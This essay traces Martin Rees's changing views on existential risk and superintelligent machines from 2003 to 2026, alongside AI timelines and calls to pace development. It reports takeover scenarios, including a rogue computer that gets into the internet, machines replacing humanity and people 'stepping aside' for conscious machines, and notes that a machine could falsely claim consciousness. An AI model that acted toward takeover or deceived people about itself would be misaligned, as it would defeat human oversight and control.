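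Even a clear win would be little evidence about the fate of civilisation. A million deaths was about one in 6,300 of the people alive in 2003, and more than fifty million people die in an ordinary year. Rees was more interested in the disruption, and expected even a fairly mild smallpox epidemic to upset daily life all over the world. Covid-19 caused disruption on that scale, and civilisation survived it.

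### What reviewers made of the machines

Few reviewers in 2003 said much about superintelligent machines. King (2003), in *Worst possible scenarios*, wrote about home-made Ebola and omnivorous nanobots but did not mention machines of this kind. The philosopher A. C. Grayling summed up the threats as nuclear, biological and environmental. Turney listed "super-intelligent robots" beside genetically modified organisms and nanomachines, but said that biological error and terror alarmed Rees most, because engineered viruses were closer to reality.

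Park counted superintelligent computers among the book's main subjects, but said only that they might never exist. He then spent several paragraphs on nanomachines. He pointed out that bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that they haven't consumed the Earth because they run out of food. This is a good argument about nanomachines, but it doesn't apply to a superintelligent machine, which could presumably work out where to find more.

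John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk (and not the Walker who wrote the BBC profile), criticized Rees's labels in a short notice of the book (2003). He objected that Rees called Kurzweil a "guru" and the physicist Freeman Dyson a "futurist", but respectfully described Joy as "co-founder of Sun Microsystems, and the inventor of the Java computer language". Walker added that James Gosling had done most of the work on Java. The complaint has some merit, since Rees used a similar label, "flaky futurologists", in 2004, and labeling people doesn't answer their arguments. But the labels are a poor guide to whom Rees agreed with. He rejected Joy's remedy despite the respectful description, and "guru" is not a harsh term for someone who was predicting near-immortality.

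Vinge used the book in a way Rees probably did not intend, as a source on the range of disasters that might prevent the singularity. He cited it for this in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon", and recommended it for the same purpose in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. Rees had listed superintelligent computers among the catastrophes, and Vinge himself had warned in 1993 that they might wipe people out, but he now treated Rees's catastrophes as the alternative to them.

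### Was the ranking reasonable in 2003?

Rees had good reason to put biology first. Early in 2001 Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, who were trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice, added a single gene to the mousepox virus and accidentally produced a strain that killed even vaccinated animals. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had looked for Ebola in Africa in the 1990s. The American National Academy of Sciences had warned that "just a few individuals with specialised skills" could make a range of lethal biological weapons cheaply and easily. By contrast, no laboratory had come close to losing control of a machine, and Rees himself judged the best computers to be about level with insects.

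Germs also suited his thesis about individuals and small groups better than superintelligent machines did, because a large company or a government was likely to build the first such machine.

According to Campbell, Rees also argued that if the nearer disasters happen, technology will never get as far as supercomputers that take over. Campbell found this a "rather dubious comfort". It is also a limited one, because Rees gave civilisation about an even chance of avoiding such a disaster, and the machines could then still be developed. The argument can therefore cut the danger from machines by about half at most.

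The case against the ranking starts from a rule that Rees gave in the Guildhall, that the seriousness of a threat is "its consequence multiplied by its probability". About 6.3 billion people were alive in 2003. If superintelligent machines had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 6.3 million, about six times the deaths in his bet. For the expected toll to fall below a million, the probability would have to be less than about one in 6,300, and "probably science fiction" suggests much less confidence than that.

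Rees was willing to reason this way about physics. One Goodreads reviewer recalled the book's odds of a disaster at a particle collider as perhaps one in 50 million, which works out at about 126 expected deaths. Rees gave that subject a 20-page chapter. He could have replied that the colliders already existed and somebody had to decide whether to switch them on. He could also have said that multiplying a made-up probability by the world's population makes almost anything look urgent, which is a fair objection to such sums. But he offered no estimate for machines.

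The dates count against him too. A danger too remote to matter by 2020, when his bet fell due, could still arrive well within the century his book was about. Moravec expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. Even if his estimate was forty years too early, they would do so before 2100.

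## How Rees's view changed after 2003

In 2012 Rees co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who developed Skype. By 2015 he was writing about superintelligent machines as something to expect, though he still thought germs and failing networks were more immediate dangers.

### The Cambridge centre

The centre's interest in machines owed a lot to Tallinn. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, recalled sharing a taxi with him in the summer of 2011. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as of heart disease or cancer, which would mean a chance of roughly one in five for people in rich countries. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he already knew Rees, then master of Trinity College, and decided to bring Rees and Tallinn together. Price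 remarked in passing that biotechnology got most of the attention in Rees's work.

Price was less pessimistic than Tallinn, but he saw strong reasons to think that intelligence would escape the limits of biology. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal, run on a modest supply of food and evolve from what earlier animals already had. Engineers face none of these limits, so human ability need not be close to the maximum. Price answered critics who say that machines will never really think by saying that what matters is how well machines can control their surroundings. An automated furniture factory could seize resources that people depend on without being able to do philosophy. He also asked doubters to say at what point between fish and humans evolution did something that no machine could do.

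He granted that biology might already have reached the upper limit of intelligence, or that people might not work out how brains produce intelligence in the foreseeable future, but he didn't think anyone should risk their grandchildren's future on either possibility. The argument makes a good case that superintelligent machines are possible, but it is much less useful for estimating when they might arrive, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

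Rees gave his own reasons for the centre in a lecture at Harvard in November 2014. He wanted researchers to find out which alleged risks were science fiction and which could become real. He thought their work would be worthwhile even if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe only in the sixth decimal place. With about seven billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 lives on average, and far more counting people who might live later. Rees had not done this kind of calculation for machines in 2003.

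### From "idiot savants" to successors

In *Will robots take over the world?* (2013), a set of interviews, Rees said that people should keep robots as "idiot savants" that calculate far better than people but cannot outwit them. He did not believe in a singularity by mid-century, but he expected robots with superhuman intellect "within a few centuries". Daniel Wolpert, a Cambridge engineer who answered the same questions, was also cautious. He thought it would be highly ambitious to expect a machine close to human creative intelligence within fifty years.

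Rees did not explain how anyone would keep robots as idiot savants for centuries. At Harvard the following year he said of biotechnology that "whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere". If that is also true of machines, somebody will eventually build one that can outwit people.

In the Harvard lecture, Rees also asked whether robots would "remain docile rather than 'going rogue'", a question he had left out in 2003 and 2004. He imagined a computer that gets into the internet and manipulates the rest of the world, because its goals have nothing to do with human wishes or because it treats people as an encumbrance. He also considered an obedient computer that gives whoever controls it dominance over international finance and strategy. He left open how likely any of this was. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind thought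 the field already needed guidelines, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such worries misguided.

In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) wrote that these experts differed over "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". He thought the rate mattered little in the long run, because the Sun has about six billion years left. On that scale, it makes no difference whether machines take forty years or four hundred to overtake people. Either way, human thought would be a brief prelude to a machine culture that spreads far beyond the Earth. This view is reasonable for an astronomer, but it is little help in deciding what to do about the machines, because forty years' notice calls for very different policies from four hundred.

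By December 2015, Rees was willing to say that machines would probably come to dominate the Earth. Rees (2015), in *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of "wet" brains, perhaps to about their present level, whereas computers have no such limits. Moravec had made much the same case in the 1980s and 1990s. Rees put human-level AI decades or centuries away. For the next ten or fifteen years, he still expected the dangers to come from people who misuse biotechnology or attack computer networks.

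Oddly, when Rees later in that article considered what could "snuff out all life", his example was a particle accelerator. He thought the unintended consequences of advanced technology might cause catastrophic setbacks but would not kill everyone. Perhaps he did not see machines replacing people as the kind of extinction that worried him. He dreaded extinction partly because it would cut off the posthuman future, and those machines would be that future.

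### *On the Future* and its critics

Rees developed the posthuman theme in *On the Future* (2018). He expected the posthuman era to begin with pioneers on Mars, who would be beyond the reach of regulators on Earth and would have a strong incentive to redesign themselves for a hostile planet. In an NBC interview quoted in Mind Matters' *Noted Astronomer Envisions Cyborgs on Mars* (2018), he described this as a new kind of evolution that works by design instead of natural selection. He also said in *Curtains For Us All?* that the posthuman era would probably not start on Earth. This fits poorly with his forecast that machines would come to dominate the Earth, unless he meant that the machines would arrive well after the posthumans on Mars.

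The economist Robin Hanson criticized this and much else in *On the Future by Rees*, published on Overcoming Bias. He noted that Rees had warned in the book against ageing scientists who overreach into other fields, then hurried through dozens of topics outside his own. On Mars, Hanson argued that people and firms gain from being near each other, so nearly all activity will stay on Earth until the planet fills up, and that anyone here who adopts posthuman technology will gain an advantage over those who don't. He suspected that Rees had put the upheaval on another planet to reassure his readers. Hanson's argument is stronger, because nobody lives on Mars in 2026 and companies on Earth are building the most capable machines.

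They also disagreed about how alien the new minds would be. Rees had "zero confidence" that the dominant intelligences of a few centuries from now would have any emotional resonance with people. Hanson replied that each change has to fit in with existing minds and institutions, which should preserve a lot of what is familiar. Current AI development gives his argument some support, since the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But a machine can learn to imitate people very well without sharing their goals.

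Rees asked about conscious machines, "why should we not welcome the prospect of their future hegemony?" Hanson answered that many people would object strongly, and that Rees should have engaged with them. One obvious objection is that people care about particular people, including their own descendants, and a wonderful machine civilisation would not make up for losing them.

Hanson was just as doubtful about the dangers that Rees considered more urgent. He saw little evidence that individuals or small groups were doing more harm than they used to. Rees had also written that in a pandemic, social order in rich countries could break down before 1 per cent of people were infected, because hospitals would overflow and key workers would stay at home. Hanson thought order would hold, and Covid-19 tested this within two years. It infected far more than 1 per cent of people in most rich countries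 and overwhelmed some of their hospitals, but social order did not break down.

### Rees on the AI boom

According to Kundu's summary in *TL;DR Shorts*, Rees said in a November 2024 video that the hype about AI was exaggerated and that people should worry less about a superintelligence taking over than about things going wrong. His alarm about machines had not simply grown as AI improved. He argued that technologies tend to improve quickly and then level off. The first Moon landing came only twelve years after the first satellite, but space flight made little progress afterwards, and airliners have barely changed since the jumbo jet.

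Rees had used similar examples in 2003. They show that rapid progress can level off. But airliners stopped getting faster largely because supersonic flight burns too much fuel and makes too much noise to be profitable. The comparison applies to AI only if AI faces a similar obstacle, and Rees did not name one.

Rees told the podcast Keen On America that he was "very skeptical" about an AI takeover. He worried more about engineered pathogens, which someone could make unnoticed in a small laboratory, and about the networks that run electricity and the internet. If those networks failed, he thought society could collapse within two or three days. He added that the risk of a catastrophe in the next ten or twenty years was perhaps higher than it had ever been.

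The host of another podcast, summarised by CSER, introduced Rees as someone who counts AI among the foremost existential risks. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if he meant the risk of depending on AI. Still, a takeover and a network failure are not sharply distinct. The rogue computer Rees imagined in 2014 did its damage by getting into the internet, and a society that depends on fragile networks would be more vulnerable to it.

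In August 2025 Rees discussed the long term with Daniel Faggella, who hosts The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*. By Faggella's account, Rees saw humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors. Faggella also reports that Rees thought losing the human species would be less of a tragedy than wasting the chance to start something greater, and that people should step aside for machines if the machines are conscious. This is very close to the view of Moravec, who wanted people to "bow out". Rees had already hoped for a posthuman future in the 2003 book, where he mourned its possible loss.

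Rees's position differs from Moravec's mainly over consciousness, which nobody can reliably test for. A machine that wanted people to step aside would have good reason to claim it was conscious.

### The appeals of September 2026

Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, seems to have had no part in the appeal that mathematicians made to the society on 16 September 2026. Green's *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) described the 42 original signatories as mathematician Fellows, and Rees is a cosmologist. They wrote to the society's president, Paul Nurse, of their "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026).

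Green answered people who suspect hype, as Rees did in 2024, by writing that mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves, perhaps better than other scientists can. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* also stated that none of its signatories had any significant involvement with AI companies.

The same month, more than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament asked the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on building superintelligent machines. Rees sits in the House of Lords, but Stan (2026) singled out other peers in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, such as Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

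### When the machines might arrive

Rees's 2013 forecast of a "few centuries" was by far the longest of the four. Moravec expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, and Joy accepted that computers would have the necessary power by about 2030.

AI developers now give dates close to Kurzweil's. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, in *'It's Soon'*, that Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence, by which he means a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI", a lower standard, before 2028, according to Digg. Neither would be a superintelligent machine. But Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks full-blown superintelligence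 could also arrive within two to three years, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview from June 2026.

Company leaders have an interest in promising investors a breakthrough soon, but that is a weaker explanation for similar forecasts from people who have given up their jobs. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* (2026). The forecasts could also be badly wrong and still count against Rees. If human-level machines took fifteen years instead of Hassabis's two to three, they would arrive in 2041, less than thirty years after Rees spoke of centuries.

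Kurzweil deserves less credit for his forecast than the dates suggest, because he was wrong about the price of computing. If the machines do arrive on his schedule, that will be partly because they needed less computing power than he thought, or because companies were willing to spend vastly more than $1,000 on computing.

### Whether machines will take over research

In 2004 the story that Rees called "probably science fiction" included machines that make all the new discoveries. Moravec and Kurzweil thought that machines would take over such work, and Joy feared that they were right. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives figures on research by the company's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves. In October the agents completed unaided an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that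 staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

The agents' success rate varied widely by task. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so OpenAI's staff evidently find the agents useful even though they fail at about half of these tasks.

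Research projects consist of many such tasks. If a project requires five in a row, and the agent cannot recover from a failure, a 46 per cent success rate gives it about a 2 per cent chance of finishing alone. At 79 per cent, the chance is about 31 per cent. So an improvement that looks modest on single tasks can greatly raise the chance of finishing a whole project. A person still has to choose the problem, check the results and fix the failures, but the rate doubled in seven months, so progress does not appear to be levelling off. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

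None of this proves that an intelligence explosion will follow, because the share of tasks completed does not show whether the gains would continue from one generation of machines to the next. But politicians now take the possibility seriously. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reported that on 30 November the prime minister warned a parliamentary committee that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction".

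### Whether anyone can hold them back

Joy hoped in 2000 that people would voluntarily give up dangerous research, Moravec thought nobody could stop it, and Rees thought a ban would be unenforceable. Events since then have mostly supported Moravec and Rees. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. The Decoder judged that this did not affect the industry's pace. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence. In its accompanying poll, reported by Fortune (2025), 64 per cent of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo.

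In 2026 AI developers began to ask for restraint themselves. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed laws that would require outside testing, let governments block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

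A 90-day wait between redesigns would greatly slow the kind of explosion that Vinge described. If the first of ten redesigns took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, all ten would take almost exactly two years. With the waits, they would take a little over four. The waits would also limit the machines to about four generations a year, however fast they became.

Critics object to pacing for different reasons. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. He worries that large companies will write rules that keep out their competitors. His suspicion is fair, since the companies asking for the rules are already ahead, but it is no reason to think the danger is imaginary. AInauten's commentary *Experts are warning*, which appears to discuss the employees' letter, counted 1,367 signatories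 but complained that they had set no concrete threshold for halting a model.

Vinge's objection, that whoever stops will lose to someone who doesn't, is harder to answer. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argued that no state has an interest in anyone building a machine that nobody can control, so all governments should be able to agree on a ban. This argument works if governments believe the machine would be uncontrollable. A government that thinks it or its rival can control the machine still has a reason to race. The British government has refused to support the parliamentarians' ban, although Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

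Rees's position on controlling technology had softened somewhat by 2015. He still doubted that anyone could enforce rules on biotechnology worldwide, but he suggested stronger global agencies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. For AI, such an agency could for now inspect the enormous data centres needed to train the most advanced models. Rees also thought the order in which technologies arrive could be crucial, and that vaccines and monitoring should come before the inventions that make them necessary. Slowing AI development would serve the same purpose if researchers used the extra time to work out how to control it.

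In 2014 Rees also suggested that the public might reasonably demand odds of disaster below one in a billion, or even one in a trillion, before allowing a physics experiment that threatened the whole Earth. No AI developer could honestly claim that the risk from a superintelligent machine is that low.
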